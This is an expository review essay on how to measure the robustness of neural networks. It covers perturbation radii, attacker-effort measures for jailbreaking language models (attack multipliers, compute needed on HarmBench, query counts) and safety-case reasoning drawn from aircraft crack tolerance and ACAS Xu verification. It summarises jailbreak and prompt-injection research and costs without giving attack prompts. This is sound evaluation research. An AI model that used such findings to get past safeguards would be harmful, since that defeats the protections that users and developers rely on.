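Without a starting input, there is also no reason to limit the distance. Researchers almost always let attackers type anything, and accepted attacks range from ordinary persuasion to strings of nonsense. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless for an image classifier because the attacker could train it to be wrong. A few inputs clearly shouldn't count as attacks, such as a request to repeat harmful text the attacker supplied, but Rando and colleagues see no general rule for separating these from real attacks.

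One could pick a starting input by convention, such as the empty prompt, and define the distance as the length of the shortest prompt that produces a harmful answer. This length is a poor measure of how well the model resists attack, because a short string of nonsense may be far harder to find than a long request in plain English.

Deciding whether an attack has succeeded is also difficult. Early studies searched the model's answer for set phrases, and most now use another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when it is useless to an attacker. They add that attackers can fool the judges, and that a defence can score almost perfectly by filtering answers with a model similar to the judge, because both miss the same things. Using human judges instead is difficult too, since people without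 expert knowledge can't easily tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

The argument is strongest for harmful answers. It is weaker when a model solves mathematics problems or summarises documents, because the correct output depends on the input and the user's text is a natural starting point for measuring distance. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model processes for someone else, is a mixed case. Rando and colleagues accept that success is often easy to measure there, for instance by checking whether the model sent an email that it shouldn't have. But the attacker can write anything, so there is still no distance to measure.

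### What the replies give up

The most direct way to define a radius for text is to restrict the task. Researchers could study attacks that add a fixed number of tokens or change a limited part of a sentence, as Chen and colleagues do. Rando and colleagues are sympathetic to this approach because small changes in a norm were also an artificial problem for images, and they recommend narrow, formal problems for scientific work. However, the results cover fewer attacks, so a model with a proven radius of six added tokens may still fail when a seventh is added. Narrow problems can also be hard, as the slow progress on CIFAR-10 shows.

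A related suggestion is to require that a model never produce some particular content. This rule is the same for every input, whereas the right answer in image classification varies from picture to picture. It is still hard to define and harder to check, because the same knowledge can take many forms and can even be spread across several answers that are each harmless.

Others would measure distance between a model's internal activations. Activations are lists of numbers, so norms apply to them, and researchers have found directions in them that help predict unwanted behaviour. Rando and colleagues are sceptical because similar detectors for adversarial images failed against later attacks, and some of the new methods have already failed too.

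An attacker chooses words, not activations, so a radius in activation space doesn't translate into a number of edits unless someone can bound how far each edit moves the activations. Zhou and colleagues note that parts of a language model may have no finite Lipschitz constant, in which case no such general bound exists. They also found that the average activation under random rewording can lie far from the original, so a ball around the original may fit even harmless rewordings badly. The choice of layer also matters. When they corrected for this shift in an eight-billion-parameter model, corrections at two early layers recovered 63 and 69 per cent of the GSM8K accuracy lost to text changes, while the same correction at a late layer made accuracy worse.

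Finally, a second model could judge the meaning of each answer. Chen and colleagues describe a certification method that would run the language model on many randomised copies of the prompt, use the judge model to label each answer safe or unsafe, and bound how far the share of safe answers can fall. These labels define failure, but the evaluator still has to choose a starting prompt and a distance.

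The guarantee would also be weak. Suppose the method blanks out 90 per cent of the tokens and the judge approves every answer. The deletion formula then guarantees only a 90 per cent probability of a safe answer after one changed token, and 81 per cent after two. That is enough for a classifier, because a majority vote turns 81 per cent into a definite answer. Free-text answers have no obvious majority, and a user who receives one of them could get an unsafe answer up to 19 per cent of the time. The model also has to reply to prompts with nine tenths of their tokens missing. Blanking out only half would leave it more to read but lower the guarantee to 50 per cent after one change. Chen and colleagues expect that practical certificates for free text may need further assumptions about the network. Even then, an evaluator with a different judge could get a different radius for the same model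 and prompt.

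## Attacker effort as an alternative measure

Prompts have no agreed perturbation radius, but an evaluator can still record how much work it takes to make a model misbehave. Engineers similarly measure a material's toughness as the energy it absorbs before it breaks. In computer security, designers use a similar quantity called the work factor, which is the effort needed to get past a protection, and compare it with the resources of a likely attacker. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the work factor as a principle from physical security that applies only imperfectly to computers.

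The work factor of a cipher is easy to state. An attacker who can only guess a 128-bit key has to try half of its 2¹²⁸ possible values on average. A language model is more like a program with a bug than a cipher. Nobody can say beforehand how long the bug will take to find, and once someone has found it, others can exploit it with almost no effort.

### Input bits per output bit

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposed counting effort in bits. The model first converts each input token into d numbers, its activations. The attacker may change the activations of the first a tokens by any amount, and tries to make the model continue with a particular sequence of t tokens. Because the change can be of any size, this measure needs no radius. Let t_max be the target length at which half of the attempts succeed. Fort found that it grows in proportion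 to the number of tokens under the attacker's control:

t_max = κa.

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate by controlling the activations of one input token.

To convert κ into bits, suppose the computer stores each activation value with p bits. Controlling one token's activations then means controlling dp bits. If the model's vocabulary has V tokens, choosing one of them takes log₂V bits, so dictating κ tokens fixes κ log₂V bits of output. If every output bit costs χ input bits, then dp = χκ log₂V, and

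κ = dp / (χ log₂V).

Fort calls χ the attack resistance. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, d is 2,048 and p is 16. V is 50,304, so each output token carries 15.6 bits. Fort measured a κ of 128, which gives χ = 32,768 / (128 × 15.6) ≈ 16. If the attacker could use every input bit fully, χ would be 1.

Fort also tested the law with less than one token's worth of control. In some runs the attacker could change only a fraction f of the activation values, and in others a single change had to steer n texts, each to a different target. The law then becomes t_max = κfa/n. Twelve combinations of a, f and n on the 1.4-billion-parameter model all fell close to this line. An evaluator could therefore measure one combination and predict the others, much as an engineer uses the formula for K.

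The eight models had between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Fort describes χ as remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25, but this range fits only the five models of the Pythia family. Of the other three, one had a χ of 28.9, Microsoft's Phi-1.5 had 26.8 and its Phi-1 had 49.0. The two Phi models have the same number of parameters, activation dimension and vocabulary, so χ evidently depends on training as well as dimension.

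κ also depends on how far the controlled tokens are from the target. In the smallest Pythia model, κ stayed the same with up to 100 tokens of other text between the attacked activations and the target. With 2,000 tokens, it fell from about 24 to 8, which triples χ.

Attackers usually control text rather than activations, so Fort also searched for replacement tokens in the smallest Pythia model. It took about 8.3 input tokens to dictate one output token. Input and output tokens carry the same number of bits, so χ is also 8.3, compared with 21.7 for activations. Fort says in the introduction that the two values are within a factor of two, but they differ by a factor of 2.6. They are still close, given that controlling one token's activations dictates about 200 times as much output as controlling the token itself. Fort takes this agreement as evidence that models are vulnerable because attackers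 control more input dimensions than the output has. The comparison covers only one small model, and a better search for tokens would lower the 8.3.

### What the bit count assumes

The value of p comes from the storage format. Fort thinks it very likely that models don't use all 16 bits of each activation value. If only about 6 of them had any effect, χ for activations would fall to 8.3 and match the result for tokens, but Fort did not measure how many do. Storing the same model with 32 bits per value would double χ without making an attack harder. Comparisons between models with the same storage format avoid this problem, and can use d/κ, the number of activation values needed per output token, which doesn't assume a precision.

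Dictating an exact output is also a different task from causing harm. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions would accept any of many wordings. If one in a thousand of the answers a model might give were harmful, the attacker would have to fix only about 10 bits of the output, whereas dictating one particular 100-token answer means fixing about 1,560 bits. An attacker who can specify the target text already has it, so making a model repeat it reveals nothing new. Exact control is more dangerous when the output is a command, such as one to delete a file.

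Fort writes that an outsider might set activations directly in systems that encode images or retrieved documents and insert them into the model as activations.

### Measurements on newer models

The closest thing to a replication on newer models comes from compression research. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one adjustable vector in front of a text and optimised it until the model, with its weights fixed, reproduced the text. Their theoretical limit on text length is Fort's formula with χ = 1, so dividing that limit by the number of tokens the vector added estimates χ. The table does this for their random word sequences, which a model can hardly predict without the vector.

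| Model | χ measured by Fort | χ implied by Kuratov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160M | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| Pythia, 410M | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| Pythia, 1.4B | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 25.0 | 19.5 |
| OLMo, 1B | – | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | – | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | – | 6.2 |

The estimates for the Pythia models are 9 to 41 per cent lower than Fort's. Kuratov and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 optimisation steps where Fort used 300, and they also defined success differently. The largest Pythia model is the most resistant of the four in both sets of results. χ is roughly 6 to 8 for the newer models, so it is not constant across language models. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better training lets a model use more of the capacity of its input vectors. If so, a low χ may reflect good training as much as fragility.

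Their results support the linear law on a newer model, though only approximately. In the smaller Llama model, one vector was enough for 512 tokens and 16 were enough for 7,168, where exact proportionality would give 8,192. The results also support counting in bits. For the larger Llama model, one vector supplied about 4,900 bits about old books, 4,800 about recent fan fiction and 4,500 about random words, although it could hold twice as many tokens of the books as of the random words. The bit counts for different kinds of text matched less closely in Pythia, where the 1.4B model gained about 800 bits on books and 1,100 on random words.

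Changing only the search method can greatly change the result. When Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, confined the optimisation to fewer dimensions, the average length of book text that one vector could reproduce rose from 335 to 957 tokens for the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 and from 214 to 697 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, it rose only from 430 to 500. SmolLM2 therefore looks harder to control than Pythia with the original search, but much easier with the restricted one.

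The definition of success matters just as much. Tarasov and colleagues found vectors for the smaller Llama model that predicted 99.0 per cent of tokens correctly when the evaluator supplied the correct preceding text. When the model had to continue from its own output, only 0.2 per cent of the text matched, because nearly all the errors were in the first two tokens and they made the text that followed wrong too. The estimates of χ from Kuratov's data assume correct preceding text, so they may overstate how much an attacker could dictate in practice.

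### Computing cost

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure attacker effort in floating-point operations, which are individual additions and multiplications. One TFLOP here means a trillion operations in total, not per second. The researchers tried to get ten open models to comply with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, using at most ten queries per request. A separate language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

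The usual result of such a test is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds within the limit. A model that complies at once then gets the same score as one that gives in on the tenth attempt. The risk-compute curve separates them. For each number of allowed queries λ, it plots the share of successful requests, R(λ), against the average computation spent per request up to that point, C(λ). The compute needed for 50 per cent success is

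C₅₀ = min{C(λ) : R(λ) ≥ 0.5},

and it counts as infinite if the attack never reaches 50 per cent within ten queries. The table gives this cost in TFLOPs for three attack families. Tulu 3 is a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Qwen models are from Alibaba.

| Model | Gradient-based | Iterative refinement | Template-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, first fine-tuning stage | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
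| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Breaking the final version of Tulu 3 takes about 504, 72 or 26 TFLOPs, depending on the attack family. An earlier version was harder to break with all three. Extra safety training increased the compute needed to attack Qwen3 with two of the families but greatly reduced it for the gradient-based one, so it isn't clear which version is tougher.

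Gradient-based attacks take 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, and template-based attacks take 2.8 times as much. Both ratios reflect model size as well as resistance. Ehghaghi and colleagues count two operations per parameter for each token processed, so a model about 15 times larger takes about 15 times as much compute to run, even if it is no harder to fool. The size difference accounts for most of the 20-fold increase.

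The 2.8-fold figure is distorted for a different reason. Its total includes the judge, an eight-billion-parameter model that uses about the same compute whichever model is under attack. Generating an answer with the 0.5B model takes only about 0.3 TFLOPs, so judging must account for nearly all of that model's 8.2 TFLOPs. A human attacker could judge the answer by reading it. Success rates after ten queries avoid both problems, and they fell from 99 to 73 per cent for gradient-based attacks but only from 99 to 94 per cent for template-based ones.

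The effort required also depends on what the attacker asks for. For the version of Qwen3 with extra safety training, template-based attacks took up to about five times as much effort in one harm category as in another. Harassment took the most and cybercrime the least. On a second set of requests, JailbreakBench, the difference was about threefold. An average over categories is therefore a poor guide to the effort needed for a particular request.

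All of these amounts are small in absolute terms. Gradient-based attacks took one to three minutes per request on one graphics processor, or 3 to 10 hours for a run of 200 requests, and the other families took 9 to 18 seconds per request. The count also leaves out the human work of inventing an attack, which may be the largest part of the effort. Attackers can also do the heavy computation on another model. Attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues developed on the 0.5B model worked on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 15 per cent of requests.

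### Effort and the four conditions

A material constant must not depend on the measuring method. Within one attack family, measurements of the compute needed are repeatable. For the final version of Tulu 3, the 95 per cent confidence interval for gradient-based attacks is about ±3 per cent. On JailbreakBench, which shares some requests with HarmBench, the three families need 494, 83 and 27 TFLOPs against the same model. But the families differ by a factor of 20, while results from ASTM's two specimen shapes agreed within 4 per cent. Attack resistance also depends on the method, since a new search method nearly tripled the length of text that a vector could control in SmolLM2.

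An evaluator could measure effort by the known attack that needs the least compute, which would give 26 TFLOPs. This is still an upper bound, because someone may find an attack that needs less. An attack test covers only the methods that somebody tried, whereas a metal specimen in a testing machine breaks by whichever mechanism needs the least force, whether or not the engineer thought of it. Ehghaghi and colleagues used no adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence and can usually break it with much less compute than fixed attacks would suggest.

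Cryptographers also rely on upper bounds, because they measure a cipher's strength by the effort the best known attack requires. They need a fairly stable understanding of that attack to choose key lengths, and each extra bit doubles the effort of guessing the key. Nobody knows of a setting in a language model that increases the effort of every attack by a known factor.

A proven lower bound would remove the dependence on known attacks. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive one from the information in a model's replies. Suppose an attacker wants to recover a hidden text that could be any of K equally likely texts, and each reply reveals at most I bits about it. To succeed with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the attacker needs

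N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂K − 1] / I

queries. If K is 2¹⁰⁰, ε is 0.1 and I is 2, that is at least 45 queries.

For harmful answers they use a simpler bound, log₂(1/ε)/I, which fails when the unknown is a yes-or-no fact. A reply that fully reveals the fact carries one bit, so one query is enough, but the formula gives seven for an error rate of 1 per cent. Their methods also tend to underestimate I, which makes the required number of queries too high. Their measurements are still useful. Across seven models, attacks took about a thousand queries when the service showed only the model's answers, about a hundred when it also showed token probabilities, and a few dozen when it showed the model's reasoning. The effort therefore depends on what the service shows as well as on the model.

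A material property should also have one value or a known spread for each material. Neither measure provides this for a language model without many qualifications, including the training stage, the harm category and the attack family. Canale (2026) similarly argues in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that how fast the effort needed to make a model safe grows with model size depends on the risk, the training method and the evaluation together. In classifiers built from Pythia, a tenfold larger model needed about four times as much computation to bring attack success below 10 per cent, while the computation needed to correct false answers in Qwen2.5 models hardly changed with size.

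Both measures do better on range of validity. Fort's law applies to exact control of random text by an attacker close to the target, and C₅₀ applies to ten queries and a named attack family. An entry of "not reached" gives no value for C₅₀, just as a K_Ic test that fails the size rule gives no valid K_Ic. For Qwen3 4B, it means only that gradient-based attacks succeeded on 36 per cent of requests within the query limit.

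Attack resistance better meets the need for a formula that extends a measured value to other loads than computation does. Fort's rule predicts the effect of controlling more tokens, fewer activation values or several texts at once, and the agreement between tokens and activations suggests that it roughly extends to another kind of access. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) notes that many attacks succeed more often with more computation, and Canale cites work in which success roughly follows a power law in the number of attempts. Such a law could extend the curve for one family of attacks to more computation, but it wouldn't convert the 504 TFLOPs of the gradient-based attack on Tulu 3 into the 26 TFLOPs of the template-based one.

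## What a radius can support in a safety argument

Attack cost and perturbation distance both describe how a network behaves in a test, but a developer or regulator needs to know whether the whole system will be safe in use. Engineers have a standard way to argue from K_Ic to the safety of an aircraft structure, and the same form of argument shows what a radius would have to contribute to a safety argument for a system that uses a neural network.

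### How toughness sets an inspection schedule

AFGROW's *Damage Size Characterizations*, from a US design handbook, explains that in an approach called damage tolerance, engineers assume every critical location already has a crack. They then show that none of these cracks can reach the critical length before inspectors find it. Toughness gives them only the critical length. They also need to know the largest crack an inspection could miss and how fast a crack grows from that size to the critical length.

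For the edge-cracked plate with a K_Ic of 30 MPa√m, the critical crack at 150 MPa was about 10 mm. In one of the handbook's examples, AFGROW assumes that a crack of 0.25 inches, or 6.4 mm, remains after a depot inspection. Suppose that each flight loads the plate once, from zero to 150 MPa. The usual growth law, the Paris law, is

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m,

where da/dN is the crack growth per load cycle and ΔK is the range of the stress intensity factor during the cycle. Plausible values for an aluminium alloy are m = 3 and C = 10⁻¹⁰, with lengths in metres. The crack then takes about 2,000 flights to grow from 6.4 mm to the critical length. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth* adds that the structure must last longer than the planned inspection interval, because growth predictions are uncertain. With a safety factor of two, inspectors would have to return within 1,000 flights.

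Doubling the toughness would extend the 2,000 flights to about 5,700. An inspection that found every crack longer than 2 mm would extend them to about 9,400 without any change to the metal.

US rules follow the same reasoning. The airworthiness regulation for large aircraft, reproduced on OMB.report, bases the first inspection of some structures on the largest flaw that manufacturing or service damage would probably leave. A military standard available on EMILSPEC requires engineers to calculate critical flaw sizes and inspection intervals from fracture tests and crack growth data. However, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts that this method may be impracticable for landing gear, and does not allow manufacturers to rely on inspections alone where many small cracks may develop at once.

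### The same argument for a network

A parallel argument would conclude that disturbances cannot make a network give a wrong answer. It has three premises.

1. The model has a radius of at least r at every input it meets in operation.
2. Real disturbances stay within r, measured in the same norm.
3. The correct answer does not change within r.

The radius in this argument must be defined relative to the correct label, so that it is zero for a misclassified input. Otherwise, a network that classified every stop sign as a speed limit sign could satisfy all three premises.

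The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but a network often can't have a minimum radius at every input. Suppose a controller's inputs vary continuously, and it should advise a left turn in some situations and a right turn in others. Even a perfect controller has to change its advice somewhere on any path between two such situations, and inputs near the change have a radius close to zero. The developer can exclude a band around each boundary from the requirement or accept either answer within it. Image classifiers may avoid the problem if pictures halfway between two classes never occur in use.

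Where the premise is possible, sampling gives only statistical support for it. If a verifier proves a radius of r at each of 3,000 inputs drawn at random from operation, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of such inputs lack it. Critical systems need far stronger evidence. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour as an example of a safety requirement. To show by sampling, with the same confidence, that fewer than one input in a billion lacks the radius, a verifier would have to prove it at about three billion inputs without a failure, and those inputs would have to represent future use.

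The limit on disturbances requires evidence about the environment, such as sensor specifications and calibration records. A distance sensor may come with a maximum error, but a camera has no comparable limit on pixel changes, since fog, dirt or a slight shift of the image can change many pixels greatly.

To show that the correct answer stays the same, the developer needs a source of correct answers other than the network, such as a physical model or human labels. Judging by human labels, about 7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images can become unrecognisable within 8/255. A larger r covers more disturbances but makes the other two premises harder to satisfy.

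### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, ought to be a favourable case because its inputs are physical measurements and a lookup table provides a reference for the correct answer. The system gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advice in the table, which takes over 2 GB. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes this as too large for older aircraft computers. An alternative design approximates the table with 45 small networks that need about 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds.

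Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built *Reluplex*, a verifier for these networks. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the table, confirming a fault already seen in simulations. These properties specify which answers are unacceptable in a region without requiring the answer to stay the same throughout it, so they avoid the problem at the boundaries.

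Their evidence on radii was much more limited. They tested one network at five arbitrary points, with l-infinity changes of 0.01 to 0.1. Three points had no adversarial example within 0.1, and the other two had a radius between 0.025 and 0.05. The slowest proof took four hours. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on smaller networks. Their verifier also used rounded arithmetic. They checked for accumulated error, but a small possibility of a false proof remains.

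Later work extended the proofs from points to regions. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports safety proofs for 177 regions of ACAS Xu inputs. The proofs ruled out every wrong answer in 125 of these regions and particular wrong answers in the other 52. A region is better evidence than a point, but a safety argument would need regions that cover the situations that occur in flight.

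None of these radii came from a sensor specification. If each input is scaled so that its full range has length 1, a change of 0.05 means about 3,000 feet of distance, 18 degrees of angle and 55 to 60 feet per second of speed. Real sensors are unlikely to have errors in those proportions. A verifier can handle a separate limit for each input just as easily, so a developer who knows the sensors should state the limits in feet and degrees instead of quoting one radius.

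Correct advice at each moment would not prove that the aircraft avoid each other, because the system gives new advice every second and the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the flight paths together. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They started from every possible near collision, with the aircraft under 500 feet apart horizontally at the same altitude, and worked backwards to see whether the aircraft could have reached it from outside the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, headings and speeds, then used the original networks to replay any collision they found.

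This search usually found a real failure in under a minute. In one case the unmanned aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. The sensor error was zero, so no guarantee about sensor error could have prevented the collision.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe when the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The original networks failed at 964 feet per second. Random simulation would probably have missed that failure, which occurred when the aircraft started at different altitudes. In 150 million simulated encounters of that kind, no near collision involved an unmanned aircraft faster than 343 feet per second.

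A bound on sensor error can still be useful as one input to a proof about collisions. Bak and Tran describe an earlier analysis of a simpler system, HorizontalCAS, that can allow for sensor uncertainty, inexact turns and pilot delay, although it used fixed speeds for both aircraft. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports safety proofs for HorizontalCAS and a vertical counterpart, but their developers describe both systems as notional examples inspired by early versions of the real ones.

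ACAS Xu remains the standard example of success in neural network verification. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies Reluplex to convolutional networks, still cites it as a sign that the technique could work on real networks. The properties verified for ACAS Xu concern single answers, and the evidence for a general radius is limited to a few points and regions.

### A general-purpose language model

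The argument fails much earlier for a general-purpose language model, because its developer can't list the inputs it will receive. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the environment of a foundation model, a large model that other companies build into many products, is typically unknown when its developer trains it. The companies that build the products therefore have to identify the hazards. Even for a known prompt, open-ended text has no agreed distance measure or definition of failure, so the developer can't state the minimum radius either.

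There is also no limit on how much an input can be disturbed. Someone could count how many typing errors people make, but a person who asks for dangerous instructions can word the request in any way, so no value of r covers every version of it.

Once someone chooses a distance, such as the number of edited words, the developer can still state that the correct answer doesn't change within r, but this is usually false because a single edit can reverse the meaning.

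A radius can still support a safety argument for a narrower task. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort maintenance reports into five categories, and 99 per cent of the reports on record contain at most three mistyped words. The company could certify a radius of three word edits for many of these reports and ask its staff whether three typing errors ever change the right category. The argument would then cover typing errors in those reports, but not reports of a new kind of fault.

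### What assurance guidance asks for

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Formal methods are mathematical proof techniques, such as those used in verifiers. Following such a methodology makes a claimed radius more credible, but the developer still needs separate evidence that real disturbances stay within that radius.

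The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls the types of attack that existing certificates cover "highly restrictive" and adds that formal proof methods do not scale to large networks, which leaves developers to rely on testing. It recommends testing every machine-learning component for resistance to adversarial attacks, reliance on accidental patterns in the data, and the ability to recognize unfamiliar objects and conditions outside the intended range of use. Some of the assumptions behind these tests can't be checked before deployment, such as the assumption that the unfamiliar objects in the tests resemble those the system will meet later.

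Bloomfield and Rushby group robustness checks with random testing and red-teaming (having people try to make the system misbehave). They think these methods give "very low confidence" because nobody understands in detail how a learned component works. They also stress that safety belongs to a system in its environment. The FAA, for example, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft. Software should also meet general quality standards, much as the metal in a component should be of good quality. A radius may likewise show that a network is of good quality, but someone still has to work out whether the system that uses it is safe in its environment.

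Bloomfield and Rushby write that accidents of modern aircraft have resulted from safety requirements that overlooked or mishandled a hazard, never from a failure to verify the system against those requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. A robustness proof can't reveal a missing requirement. They therefore recommend adding a guard, a simpler and thoroughly verified component that checks the network's output while the system runs. A guard works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it.

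Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat robustness as one of six aspects of reliability, along with consistency, predictability, safety, recoverability and governability (whether people can audit and constrain the system). For robustness, they ask how performance changes when someone rephrases a prompt, a software tool fails or conditions shift slightly, and whether it declines gradually or collapses.

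Pan and colleagues also describe attack size as a form of stress in accelerated testing. In such tests, engineers commonly heat a part so that it fails sooner, then use a known law to convert hours at high temperature into years of normal use. In the paper's example, researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier at several noise levels and modelled the number of errors, but no comparable law converts those errors into a failure rate in service. A failure rate also needs a measure of use, such as distance driven, and a radius contains none. The rate for Waymo's test cars, for example, was 0.083 exits from autonomous mode per thousand miles in data from 2017 to 2019.

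Their advice on updates is a rough counterpart to inspection intervals. Evidence about one configuration may no longer hold when the model, its data sources or its tools change, so developers should retest the affected parts. Engineers can use a crack growth law to schedule the next inspection in advance, but the timing of a retest depends on when somebody changes the system.

### The dispute over small perturbations

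Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most work on small perturbations has little to do with security. They looked for a real product that someone would want to attack using only changes people cannot notice, and found no convincing example. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop or refilm the picture to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, which takes less skill than designing a subtle pattern.

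The best MNIST defence of the time was a network trained to resist l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. An attack that altered only the background and left the digit clearly readable defeated it on every image. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well, taking a median of six tries.

They also object that defences often increase errors on unaltered images, so an attacker who submits such images will succeed more often. The top RobustBench network for CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.4 per cent of unaltered images, against 0.5 per cent for the best ordinary classifier, so this attack works about 13 times as often on the robust network.

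Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of this argument, writing that the total number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. The choice of network should depend on how often attacks occur. Of the two CIFAR-10 networks, the robust one classifies 75.28 per cent of images correctly under attacks of up to 8/255, while an ordinary network typically gets almost none right. The robust network should therefore make fewer errors overall if more than about 7 per cent of its inputs are attacks of this kind. Goodfellow also defended the study of small perturbations as basic research that might later help security.

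Each position is reasonable for some systems. If a sensor has a known maximum error, a proof that errors of that size can't produce dangerous advice is worth having, even though it rules out only one hazard. If an attacker can do anything to a road sign, a larger pixel radius offers little protection, and developers should probably work on the rest of the car instead. Gilmer and colleagues note that a self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway, because wind blows them over. A car that can do so is also safer when a sticker makes a sign unreadable to its network. Designing for a missed sign is closer to damage tolerance than measuring a radius is, because engineers who use damage tolerance assume from the start that a crack exists.
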